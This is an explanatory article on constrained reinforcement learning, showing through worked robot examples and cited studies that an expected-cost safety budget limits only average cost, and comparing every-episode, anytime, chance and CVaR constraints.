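# What an expected-cost budget does and does not guarantee in safe reinforcement learning

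## What a cost budget per episode promises

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch concerned with what the agent should avoid while doing this, such as collisions, overheated motors or harmful answers. Researchers often write the safety requirement as a budget. They record a cost whenever something undesired happens, and they require the average cost of a run to stay at or below a number they choose beforehand. This requirement is easy to write down and convenient to train against, but it limits only the average over many runs, so "the agent keeps within its safety budget" is easily misread as a claim about every run.

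### Episodes, costs and the constrained model

Suppose a small robot delivers parcels inside an office building. One complete trip, from the mail room to a desk, is an *episode*. The robot chooses its movements by a rule called its *policy*, which may involve chance. At a crowded corridor, for example, the policy might send the robot left seven times in ten and right the other three. Each time the robot bumps into something, a sensor records a *cost* of 1, and the cost of the episode is the sum over the trip. If 70% of trips cost 0, 20% cost 1 and 10% cost 3, the *expected cost* is the probability-weighted average, 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5 bumps per trip. This is an average for that policy in that building, and any single trip will come out above or below it.

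The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action. At each step the agent collects a reward and a cost. Write R for the sum of the rewards over an episode and C for the sum of the costs. The agent's problem is then to

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expected value over everything that chance decides: the starting situation, the policy's own random choices and the way the world responds. The number d is the *cost budget*.

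The usual reference for the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. These are typical concerns in running a communication network, but the formulation has since spread well beyond that field. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count the expected sum of costs among the most popular. They attribute its popularity to the fact that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so a designer can add the two together with a weight and use existing methods for maximising reward.

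Papers differ in how they add up costs. Many discount them, so a cost counts for less the later it comes. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 500 weighs about 0.007 times as much as one at the start. Others track the average cost per step of a task that never ends. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding bound on that long-run average. Only the undiscounted sum counts events, so it is the natural meaning of "cost per episode".

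### The case for picking the outcome

In November 2019 the AI company OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which a robot does a task amid clutter and incurs a cost for each unsafe contact. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the appeal of a budget with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training, and if the pay per trip is high enough, the car may learn to drive recklessly and pay the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead fixes an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

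The adjustable fine is quite literal. The common training method, which takes its name from the mathematician Lagrange, has the agent maximise

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d),

where λ is the fine per unit of cost. After each batch of episodes the algorithm compares the average cost of the batch with d. If the average is above the budget, λ goes up and the agent learns to avoid cost more strongly; if it is below, λ comes down.

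A cost budget lets the designer state a safety requirement in meaningful units. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check before training what level of safety a fixed penalty will produce. A penalty that is too small teaches unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may stop the agent from learning anything.

*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026) supports these claims with an example from outside safety proper. It trained controllers for three simulated underwater vehicles on four tasks each, and compared a fixed reward for gentle action with a power budget in watts. When a tiltrotor vehicle had to hover, the controller with no energy term drew 1,908 watts on average. The fixed reward should have saved power, but raised this to 2,029 watts.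 The budgeted controller drew 751 watts, though its success rate fell from 71% to 56%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the fixed reward, which acted on the size of the commands, while the budget acted on measured power. The budgeted controller used the least power in all twelve combinations of vehicle and task.

### From "never" to an average

The Safety Gym paper opens with a stricter standard than the collision rate. Ray and colleagues write that some errors are unacceptable, for example that robots which interact with people "should never cause injury to the humans while exploring". Their experiments require an expected cost of at most 25 per episode, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1.

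Ray and colleagues equate making a system safe with reducing or avoiding harm, which in practice means avoiding hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. They cite systems safety standards, including NASA's. Avoiding something is a constraint, so they propose constraints as the natural form for safety requirements. They adopt the CMDP, which they call the "de-facto standard", as their mathematical framework, and a CMDP constrains an expectation or a long-run average. They mention that others have extended the framework to constrain the probability of a high cost or the average cost of the worst episodes, but their own experiments use neither extension.

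So the move to a CMDP drops the "never" without argument. Ray and colleagues argue well for constraints over fixed penalties, but their argument would support a limit on every episode just as readily as a limit on the average. They come closest to defending the sum of costs when they justify a different choice, judging a training run by its cost per step. There they say that equal sums of costs "typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". That is true where each unit of cost is about as bad as any other, wherever it falls, but it describes injuries poorly.

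They also observe that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer, and they treat the budget as that point. Such a point is plausible for motor temperature, but for injuries to people it is hard to see where it could lie other than at zero.

A budget of zero would guarantee that the agent never incurs a cost, because costs cannot be negative and their expected value can be zero only if episodes with any cost have probability zero. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* that with a budget close to zero, the agent often either fails to improve at its task or ends up with a cost above zero, especially when an episode has thousands of steps.

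The hazards in Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym are simulated, such as circles on the floor and fragile "vases", and users choose d themselves, so no one was proposing to allow 25 injuries per trip. But in its post, OpenAI also hoped that such measures might one day help governments create safety standards, and a standard that limits only average harm would permit some harms that an outright ban would forbid.

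### What the budget does promise

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a compact example, also with a budget of 25. A policy incurs zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. The mean is (90 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10. The policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, while one episode in ten costs four times the budget. (Their measurements of trained agents suggest that such lopsided costs are common in some tasks.)

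Knowing that this policy has an expected cost of 10 is still useful, because it predicts the average cost in the long run. Suppose each episode independently has a 10% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. The mean of the squared cost is 0.1 × 100² = 1,000, the variance is 1,000 − 10² = 900, and the standard deviation is 30. That is three times the mean, so the cost of a single episode is close to unpredictable. However, the mean of n episodes has a standard error of 30/√n, which is 3 for 100 episodes and 0.3 for 10,000. After 10,000 episodes, the average cost will almost certainly lie between 9 and 11, and the total will be close to 100,000. About 1,000 of those episodes will have cost 100 each, since running more episodes does not make the bad ones any rarer.

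Without further knowledge of the policy, the budget still gives a weaker assurance of the same sort if there is a maximum cost per episode. In the Safety Gym experiments the maximum is 1,000, one unit for each step. A cost between 0 and 1,000 with a mean of at most 25 has a standard deviation of at most √(25 × 975), about 156, so the average of 10,000 independent episodes has a standard error of at most 1.6, whatever the distribution. Without a maximum, no such bound exists, and a rare, enormous cost can be missing from the observed average for a very long time.

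These calculations hold only if the policy stays the same. An operator who retrains the agent every month has a new expected cost every month, and even switching off a policy's randomness for the test, as Tetteh and Fleming do, strictly speaking produces another policy. The environment must stay the same too. Ray and colleagues shuffle the layout of obstacles at the start of each episode, and their averages hold for that mixture of layouts. When they made the environments denser in hazards, the average cost of their unconstrained agents jumped. The episodes must also be independent, or nearly so, because a fault that affects many of them at once makes the average converge far more slowly.

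A trained policy may also fail to meet its budget. Its expected cost cannot be observed directly, so *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates it, as is usual, by averaging over finitely many test episodes. Ray and colleagues found that their Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably" enforced the constraint across 18 environments, while Constrained Policy Optimization, which recomputes the penalty at each update, removed less than half of an unconstrained agent's excess cost. But when Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on a navigation task with a budget of 25, four had mean costs between 47 and 55. They note that with neural networks, the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that even the mean cost stays within budget.

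If the policy does meet the budget and the conditions hold, an average is the right promise wherever the person who bears the cost cares about the total and can offset a bad episode with a good one. If the invented delivery robot's bumps only scuff skirting boards, the building manager can plan for roughly 5,000 scuffs in 10,000 trips, and it hardly matters to her which trips produce them. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2022), in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, describe a battery-powered radio transmitter that must keep its average queue of waiting packets short while using as little power as it can. The sensible policy transmits at high power when the queue is long or the channel is good, and saves energy at other times. A strict cap at every moment would rule this out. Wang and colleagues likewise say that they treat thruster power as a resource, not a hazard, and *ECO* (2026),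 a study of walking in humanoid robots, recommends constraints on expected cumulative cost for long-term requirements such as limiting energy use. A soft limit can be reasonable for other physical systems too. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) describes it as common in real-world systems for small violations to be acceptable in return for a large gain in performance.

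Whether a budget on expected cost is suitable depends on whether a surplus in one episode can make up for a shortfall in another. For energy, it sometimes can't. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A stranded driver can't use the charge left over from last week's trips. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They find a budget on expected cost suitable for total energy consumption, but consider constraints at every step "indispensable in accident and damage avoidance".

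If some of the delivery robot's bumps are into people, the figure of 0.5 bumps per trip is just as accurate, but the people in the corridor will want to know more than that. Someone who hears that an agent "stays within its safety budget" may take the phrase as any of three stronger promises: that no episode will ever cost more than the budget, that the probability of a catastrophe (an event so severe that its chance matters separately from the average) is acceptably small, or that no particular person bears more than a small risk of harm, whatever the average over everyone.

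## Why an average does not limit each episode

A budget of 25 per episode limits the expected cost, so a single episode can exceed 25. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that its constraint on expected cost is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d", where d is the budget and a trajectory is the record of one episode.

### The every-episode limit and the anytime limit

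Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the costs of successive steps, C for their sum over the episode, and P for probability. The same number d can then appear in three different requirements:

- the average budget: E[C] ≤ d
- the every-episode limit: P(C ≤ d) = 1
- the anytime limit: P(c₁ + … + c_t ≤ d at every step t) = 1

Papers usually call the every-episode limit an "almost-sure" constraint. The anytime limit comes from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024), which illustrates it with a car. The fuel burned is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tank holds 50 litres, and that reaching a filling station takes 60 litres, where the car adds 30. The total cost of the trip is 30, so it satisfies the every-episode limit. But the cost passes 50 before the car reaches the station, so the car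 runs out of fuel and the trip violates the anytime limit.

An anytime limit implies an every-episode limit because it applies at every step, including the last. An every-episode limit implies the average budget, since numbers that never exceed 25 cannot average more than 25. If costs cannot be negative, as with collisions, the running total never falls, so the every-episode and anytime limits are the same. The average budget does not imply the every-episode limit unless the budget is zero.

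In their survey, Wachi and colleagues sort seven common constraints into those that limit an expected value and those that must hold with probability one. They show that, when costs are non-negative, limiting the total cost is equivalent to limiting each step's cost to what remains of the budget. An agent that has incurred a cost of 20 out of a budget of 25 may incur at most 5 on its next step. If the budget limits the average total, the same conversion only requires that the *expected* cost of the next step not exceed the *expected* remainder. So a constraint that applies at every step may still limit only averages. Even a fixed cap of 1 on the cost of each step allows a total of 1,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

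### Two routes and a budget of 25

A policy can meet a cost budget on average and still far exceed it in some episodes. Suppose a courier robot has a budget of d = 25 and can take one of two routes. The slow route earns a reward of 1 and incurs no cost. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and always incurs a cost of 100.

The robot's policy is defined by the probability p that it takes the fast route. Its expected reward is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p, and its expected cost is 100p. Expected reward rises with p, so the best policy under the average budget of 25 uses the largest p allowed, which is 0.25. The robot then takes the fast route in a quarter of episodes and earns an average reward of 3.25 per episode.

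Three quarters of the episodes have zero cost and the rest have a cost of 100, so no episode has the average cost of 25. The limit on each episode rules out every policy with p above zero, which leaves only the slow route, with a reward of 1.

The high-cost episodes result from maximising reward under an expected-cost budget, not from an accident of training. Each slow trip leaves 25 units of the budget unused, and a method that maximises reward will use them wherever they add the most reward. Suppose engineers pad the robot so that a fast trip costs 50 instead of 100. The best policy then takes the fast route half of the time. The reward rises to 5.5, but the expected cost stays at 25 because the extra fast trips cancel out the safety improvement. Lowering the budget reduces the expected cost only by making fast trips rarer. Without the padding, a robot with d = 5 takes the fast route on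 average once in twenty trips, and that trip still costs 100.

The best policy also has to randomise. Without randomising, the robot can only take the slow route every time or the fast route every time, and only the slow route meets the budget. McMahan and Zhu observe that constraints on expected cost typically require random policies, whereas under an anytime limit some deterministic policy is always at least as good. If a random policy respects the limit with probability one, every action it might take is safe, so one can replace each random choice with whichever of those actions leads to the most reward. Under an average budget this replacement fails, because the fast route earns more reward but exceeds the budget if the robot always takes it.

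An agent can meet an average budget by keeping safety costs low from some starting positions and letting them run high from others. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, a task they had designed so that performance was tied to safety cost. Agents trained with two methods that use an average budget, the Lagrangian method and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), learned to limit the safety cost from some starting positions and to pursue the task from others. The average cost stayed within the budget, but costs varied widely between episodes, and some episodes resembled those of an agent trained without a constraint.

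### What the multiplier responds to

The Lagrangian method takes no account of this spread. In its simplest form, its adjustment of the fine λ after each batch of episodes is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (mean cost of the batch − d)),

where η is a small step size. Take η = 0.001, d = 25 and a batch of 100 episodes. If every episode costs 45, the mean exceeds the budget by 20 and λ rises by 0.02. If 45 episodes cost 100 and the other 55 cost nothing, the mean is again 45 and λ again rises by 0.02. The agent's own incentives are just as indifferent to the spread, since each unit of cost carries the same fine whether it is the first in the episode or the hundredth.

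The courier robot's fine, λ, can be calculated exactly. In the Lagrangian objective, E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), the slow route scores 1 + 25λ and the fast route scores 10 − 75λ. The fast route scores higher when λ is below 0.09, and the slow route scores higher when λ is above it. At 0.09 both routes score 3.25, so every mixture of them does too, including the one that meets the budget exactly. In training, λ will tend to hover around 0.09.

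Now add a middle route that earns 3 and costs 25 every time.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Costliest episode | Average budget | Every-episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 1 | 0 | 0 | Met | Met |
| Always middle | 3 | 25 | 25 | Met | Met |
| Fast a quarter of the time, otherwise slow | 3.25 | 25 | 100 | Met | Broken |
| Always fast | 10 | 100 | 100 | Broken | Broken |

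The middle route and the mixture have the same expected cost, so the multiplier penalises them equally. The method selects the mixture because its reward is 0.25 higher, even though the middle route would have kept every episode within the budget. To favour the steadier policy, the constraint would have to depend on the shape of the cost distribution, as a constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes) does.

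In the Safety Gym experiments of Sootla and colleagues, the Lagrangian method and CPO lowered the average cost but did not reduce its variance, and many episodes remained far above the budget. The test was lenient because the budget equalled the average cost of an unconstrained agent, so the methods had little to correct. Sootla and colleagues also tried a more refined controller for λ, like those in thermostats. Training became more stable, but the final results were similar, as one would expect if the controller still regulates only the average.

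### The exception at zero

If costs cannot be negative, an expected-cost budget of zero is equivalent to a limit of zero on every episode. Discounting does not change this, because a positive cost remains positive after it is discounted. With negative costs, the two would no longer be equivalent, because an episode with a cost of 1 and another with a cost of −1 average to zero.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) use this equivalence to express the requirement "never enter an unsafe state" in a form that works with standard training methods. They argue that when any violation is catastrophic, a positive budget is meaningless as a safety requirement and in practice becomes another setting to tune.

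Meeting an expected-cost budget rules out collisions in individual episodes only if the budget is exactly zero. If each collision costs 1, an expected cost of 0.01 can mean a collision in one episode out of a hundred. Setting the budget to zero does not ensure that trained agents meet it. In *AutoCost* (2023), He, Zhao and Liu trained agents in Safety Gym with two standard methods, CPO and a Lagrangian method. With a budget of 0.5, the average cost fell to about 0.5, but with a budget of zero, it levelled off above zero under both methods, however long the training.

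He and colleagues then tested negative budgets. With a budget of −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations, and with −1 it reached zero, but its performance at the task dropped sharply. When the budget is unattainable, CPO updates the policy only to reduce cost. The negative budgets had little effect on the Lagrangian method. This fits the update rule above, where changing d from 0 to −0.1 adds only a small constant to each adjustment of λ.

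Changing the definition of the cost worked better. The usual cost is 0 outside a hazard and 1 inside it, so it gives no warning before the robot enters the hazard. AutoCost adds a second cost, which a small neural network computes from the robot's sensors. An evolutionary search chooses the network's 41 parameters. It starts from 50 random candidates, trains agents with each, keeps the best tenth and varies them to produce the next generation. The winning network assigns a cost to being close to a hazard, which amounts to a safety margin.

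With this extra cost, both methods reached zero recorded violations for a wheeled robot, and for a simple robot in four combinations of task and obstacle, three of which the search had never used. With a four-legged robot, only the Lagrangian method reached zero, and CPO failed to learn the task. Reward fell, although less than with a wide margin that He and colleagues had set by hand. The agents still missed their target of zero *combined* cost, but they did so by entering the margin without hitting anything.

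Two years later, Wagner and colleagues still describe existing methods as either breaking a zero-cost constraint or satisfying it with very poor task performance. They illustrate part of the problem with an agent that can enter a room where one action is dangerous and another is safe and rewarding. The best policy enters the room and takes the safe action. But as long as the agent sometimes takes the dangerous action, CPO uses each update to reduce cost as fast as possible, partly by steering the agent away from the room. The agent may end up perfectly safe but never collect the reward.

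Wagner and colleagues' own method requires each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest cost reduction available, and uses the remaining freedom to improve reward. For an idealised version in a finite world, they prove that the cost converges to zero and the reward to the best that zero-cost policies allow. For the version that trains neural networks, they show only that sufficiently small updates reduce the cost. They claim "high safety" for this version in their experiments, which is a weaker claim than zero violations.

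### Keeping track of the remaining budget

Other methods aim to limit the cost of each individual episode. In Sauté RL, by Sootla and colleagues, the agent tracks a remaining budget that starts at d and falls with each cost. The agent observes this budget, so its policy can depend on it. While the budget is zero or more, the agent earns its ordinary reward. Once the budget is negative, the agent receives a large penalty at every step instead. Because this makes the constraint part of the environment, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent.

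Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, explain why the agent needs to know how much of its budget remains. In their example, two paths to a goal both lead through a hazardous area and cross on the way. Either path alone stays within the budget, but starting on one and switching to the other at the crossing can exceed it. A policy that depends only on the robot's position cannot account for how the robot got there. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the agent's observations in the double-pendulum task but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse.

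With an infinite penalty, the best policy keeps every episode within the limit, provided that some policy can. Real training needs a finite penalty, so the agent can still gain by accepting a small risk of breaking the budget. If the penalty for breaking it totals 200 and a risky action adds 1 to the reward, the action raises the expected return after penalties whenever the chance of breaking the budget is below 1 in 200. Raising the penalty helps only up to a point. In the double-pendulum task, an increase from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some reappeared at 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

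On a pendulum task, Sauté RL kept every test episode within the budget with three learning algorithms and 100 test episodes for each of five training runs. The Lagrangian methods and CPO each had episodes over the limit. In the more complicated Safety Gym, a few Sauté RL episodes also exceeded the budget. Most Sauté RL episodes there got as much reward as the Lagrangian agent's, but in a few the agent put staying within its budget ahead of the task, which lowered the average reward.

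Sauté RL also adds one variable to the problem for each constraint, so it may need more training data than a Lagrangian method, and it does not prevent violations during training. In their paper on exploration, Sootla and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to avoid all violations when the agent starts without a model of its environment. However, an operator can change the budget without retraining, because the budget only sets the starting value of the added variable. In tests, agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40, 60 and 80.

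### The computational price of an anytime limit

McMahan and Zhu also add the running cost to the state, but they remove unsafe actions, whereas Sauté RL penalises them. Their algorithm works forwards from the initial state, where the running cost is zero. At each combination of state and running cost, it permits an action only if the total would stay within the budget whatever cost the action incurred. It then searches for the most rewarding policy that uses only permitted actions. If every course of action eventually leads to a point where no action is permitted, it reports that the problem has no solution.

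McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under the anytime limit is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a sack. At each step, the agent can take or leave one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. The budget is the capacity of the sack, so the best policy under the anytime limit is the best way to pack. With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both, whatever its reward, is NP-hard.

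An average budget makes the same packing problem easy, because a policy can in effect pack half an item by taking it half of the time. The courier robot's fast route is an item of value 9 (the extra reward) and weight 100, and the sack holds 25. The whole item does not fit, but an average budget lets the robot pack a quarter of it by taking the fast route a quarter of the time.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and many safety costs are easier to handle. If the robot counts collisions one by one and may have at most 25, the running total has only 26 permitted values, so the enlarged problem remains manageable. McMahan and Zhu show more generally that their method is efficient when a few digits are enough to record the costs. For costs that need more digits, their approximation achieves the best possible reward but may exceed the budget by a small chosen margin. It is efficient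 as long as no single cost is extremely large.

A small change in a strict limit can also change the reward abruptly. With the three routes above and a budget of 25, the every-episode limit allows the middle route, which earns a reward of 3. At a budget of 24.9, the middle route no longer qualifies, and the reward drops to 1. Under the average budget, the same change lowers the reward only from 3.25 to 3.241. A designer who sets a strict limit therefore has to know the costs fairly precisely.

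Training with a very small average budget does not solve the problem either. McMahan and Zhu show that the best policy under an average budget can exceed an anytime limit by an arbitrarily large amount, and that a budget small enough to prevent this can reduce reward by an arbitrarily large amount. In the example, only an average budget of zero excludes the fast route, and it also excludes the harmless middle route.

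### Checking each action before it happens

Another approach filters a trained policy's actions at run time without changing the policy. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and uses the result as the cost limit for the next step. The filter lowers this limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the policy proposes an action that would exceed the limit, the filter substitutes a safer one.

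An allowance of this kind never exceeds what remains of the budget, so the running total cannot pass d. But this holds only if the filter predicts an action's cost correctly and an admissible substitute always exists. Tomashevskiy states both conditions and assumes in his proofs that a substitute exists.

Dividing the budget evenly works better for costs that vary by degree, such as closeness to another car in Tomashevskiy's merging task, than for all-or-nothing events. With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps, the allowance for the first step is 0.025, so the filter would block any action with a cost of 1. If the agent had incurred no costs until then, the filter would first allow such an action about 25 steps before the end, and the agent could then take one at nearly every remaining step.

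Tomashevskiy tested the filter on four simulated driving tasks, using the same learned policy in each comparison. The average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Some collisions still occurred because the filter limits an estimate of closeness, not collisions themselves. In the merging task under the strongest changes in traffic, the rate fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198, which is well within the variation between runs.

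Tomashevskiy proves that the filter reduces reward only slightly if it rarely intervenes. If it replaces at most 1% of actions, each replacement reduces reward by at most 1 unit, and the discount factor is 0.99, the loss is at most 0.01 × 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 unit. However, the proof compares the original and substitute actions in the same situation, so it leaves out any later loss caused by the situation the substitute leads to.

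### When no policy can comply

A good argument for average budgets is that an every-episode limit may be impossible to meet in a random world. Suppose that on any trip, slow or fast, there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone runs into the courier robot, at a cost of 100. This adds 0.0001 to the expected cost and barely changes the best policy under the average budget, but neither route now satisfies the every-episode limit. McMahan and Zhu's algorithm would correctly return "Infeasible", which gives the operator no reason to prefer the slow route, even though the slow route breaks the limit once in a million trips and the fast route breaks it every time.

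Engineers often model disturbances such as gusts of wind with a normal distribution, which gives some probability to a gust of any strength. Under such a model, there may be no policy that avoids a hazard with probability one. The theorem behind Sauté RL does not apply then, because it requires that a compliant policy exist.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the lack of a safe action as the main difficulty with strict limits. If the remaining allowance is 0.1 and every available action costs 0.5, the agent will exceed the limit whichever action it takes. They therefore assume that some policy can meet the limit with a small margin, and they give the agent an emergency stop that returns it to its starting point. The agent estimates each action's cost and the uncertainty of that estimate, and it stops when no action is safe enough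 after allowing for the uncertainty. Each stop carries a penalty, so the agent learns to avoid the step that led to it.

In their Safety Gym experiments, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues report no violations even during training, which neither AutoCost nor Sauté RL is designed to achieve. The result depends on the emergency stop. A delivery robot can usually halt and wait for help, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Even where stopping is possible, someone may have to come and restart the machine. Early in training, when the agent's estimates are poor, it will often stop unnecessarily.

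Where no such stop exists, a designer can still use a chance constraint, which allows an episode to exceed the limit with a small stated probability. If the courier robot may exceed its budget on at most one trip in 100,000, the slow route meets the constraint, but the policy that takes the fast route a quarter of the time does not.

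## How bad the worst episodes are, and how to measure them

A chance constraint limits how often episodes exceed the budget, but not by how much. If the courier robot may exceed a cost of 25 on one trip in ten, a trip with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 1,000. To limit the size of the excess too, a designer has to measure the *tail*, the episodes with the highest costs in the distribution. The usual measures are value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which come from finance.

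### Computing VaR and CVaR

Choose a fraction α of episodes, such as a tenth. VaR is the lowest cost level that at most this fraction of episodes exceeds, and CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction α. In symbols,

VaR_α(C) = the smallest z for which P(C > z) ≤ α

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u(C) du, with u running from 0 to α.

The integral averages the cost levels from VaR up to the top of the distribution, so it gives the average cost of the worst episodes.

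Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 trips. Fourteen have a cost of 0, and the other six have costs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 60 and 140, so the mean is 250 / 20 = 12.5. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth consists of two trips. VaR is 20, the lowest cost that at most two trips exceed. CVaR is the average cost of the worst two trips, (60 + 140) / 2 = 100.

With a budget of 25, the mean and VaR are both within the budget, while CVaR is four times the budget. If the costliest trip had cost 290 instead of 140, the mean would be 20 and CVaR would be 175, but VaR would still be 20. VaR is the cost at which the tail begins, so it doesn't depend on how large the costs beyond that point are. Limiting VaR to d is the same as imposing a chance constraint, because VaR is at most d exactly when at most a fraction α of episodes cost more than d.

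There is another formula for CVaR, which Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use as their definition. With α as the size of the tail, it reads

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over z of z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α.

The minimum is at z = VaR, so CVaR equals VaR plus a term for how far the worst episodes exceed it. In the sample, the two costliest trips exceed the VaR of 20 by 40 and 120. The excess averages 8 over all 20 trips, and 20 + 8/0.1 is again 100.

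### What a limit on CVaR guarantees

A policy with a CVaR of at most d also meets the average budget, because the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes. Such a policy exceeds d in at most a fraction α of episodes. If it exceeded d more often, every episode in the worst fraction α would have a cost above d, so their average would be above d too.

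When costs cannot be negative, the limit also bounds how often very costly episodes occur. Take any cost level k above d, and let p be the probability that an episode costs at least k. This p must be smaller than α, because otherwise every episode in the worst fraction α would cost at least k, and CVaR would exceed d. The worst fraction α therefore contains all the episodes that cost k or more. Even if its other episodes cost nothing, its average is at least pk/α. That average is at most d, so

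P(C ≥ k) ≤ αd / k.

With d = 25 and α = 0.1, at most one episode in 400 can cost 1,000 or more. Under the average budget, the same reasoning gives a weaker bound of d/k, or one episode in 40.

Limiting CVaR reduces the reward of the courier robot from the previous section. Its slow route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and its fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 100. If it takes the fast route with a probability p of at most 0.1, the worst tenth of its trips includes all the fast ones, and any slow ones in that tenth add no cost, so CVaR is 100p / 0.1 = 1,000p. A CVaR limit of 25 therefore allows the fast route on at most one trip in 40 (p = 0.025), for an expected reward of 1 + 9 × 0.025 = 1.225, compared with 3.25 under the average budget. A VaR limit of 25 would allow the fast route on one trip in ten, for an expected reward of 1.9, even if the fast route had a cost of 10,000.

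For other values of α, the CVaR limit allows the fast route on a fraction 0.25α of trips. At α = 1, the "worst fraction" includes every episode, so CVaR is the mean and the robot may take the fast route on a quarter of trips, as under the average budget. As α approaches zero, so does the permitted fraction, and the CVaR limit approaches the every-episode limit.

Keeping the mean cost within budget also limits CVaR, but the limit is high. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) derive that if a policy's costs are non-negative and their mean is at most d, its CVaR is at most d/α, apart from estimation error. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, the limit is 250. A policy that costs 250 in a tenth of episodes and nothing in the rest reaches it.

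A designer could therefore enforce a CVaR limit of 25 with an average budget of 2.5. The two limits give the same policy when there are two routes, but different policies when the robot also has the middle route, which earns 3 and always costs 25. The CVaR limit lets the robot take the middle route every time, for a reward of 3. The average budget allows it on only one trip in ten, so the best reward stays at 1.225. A very small average budget restricts steady, tolerable costs as well as the bad episodes that a CVaR limit targets.

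### The worst tenth in trained agents

Researchers who test agents in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, usually report the mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming also measured the tail. They ran the final policy from each training run for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a new layout each time, and averaged the costs of the ten costliest episodes. This average estimates CVaR at α = 0.1. They called a policy tail-safe if the average was within the budget of 25.

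The five algorithms tested are standard ones that aim to limit the mean cost. Three combine the Lagrangian method with different learning algorithms (SAC, TRPO and PPO). The other two are CPO and FOCOPS, which has simpler updates. In the PointGoal tasks, a small robot drives to a series of targets among hazards, with more hazards at level 2. In PointButton1, it has to press the right buttons. The last column of the table gives the share of the total cost that comes from the worst tenth of episodes, calculated from the previous two columns as 0.1 × CVaR / mean.

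| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR | Share of cost in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
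| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

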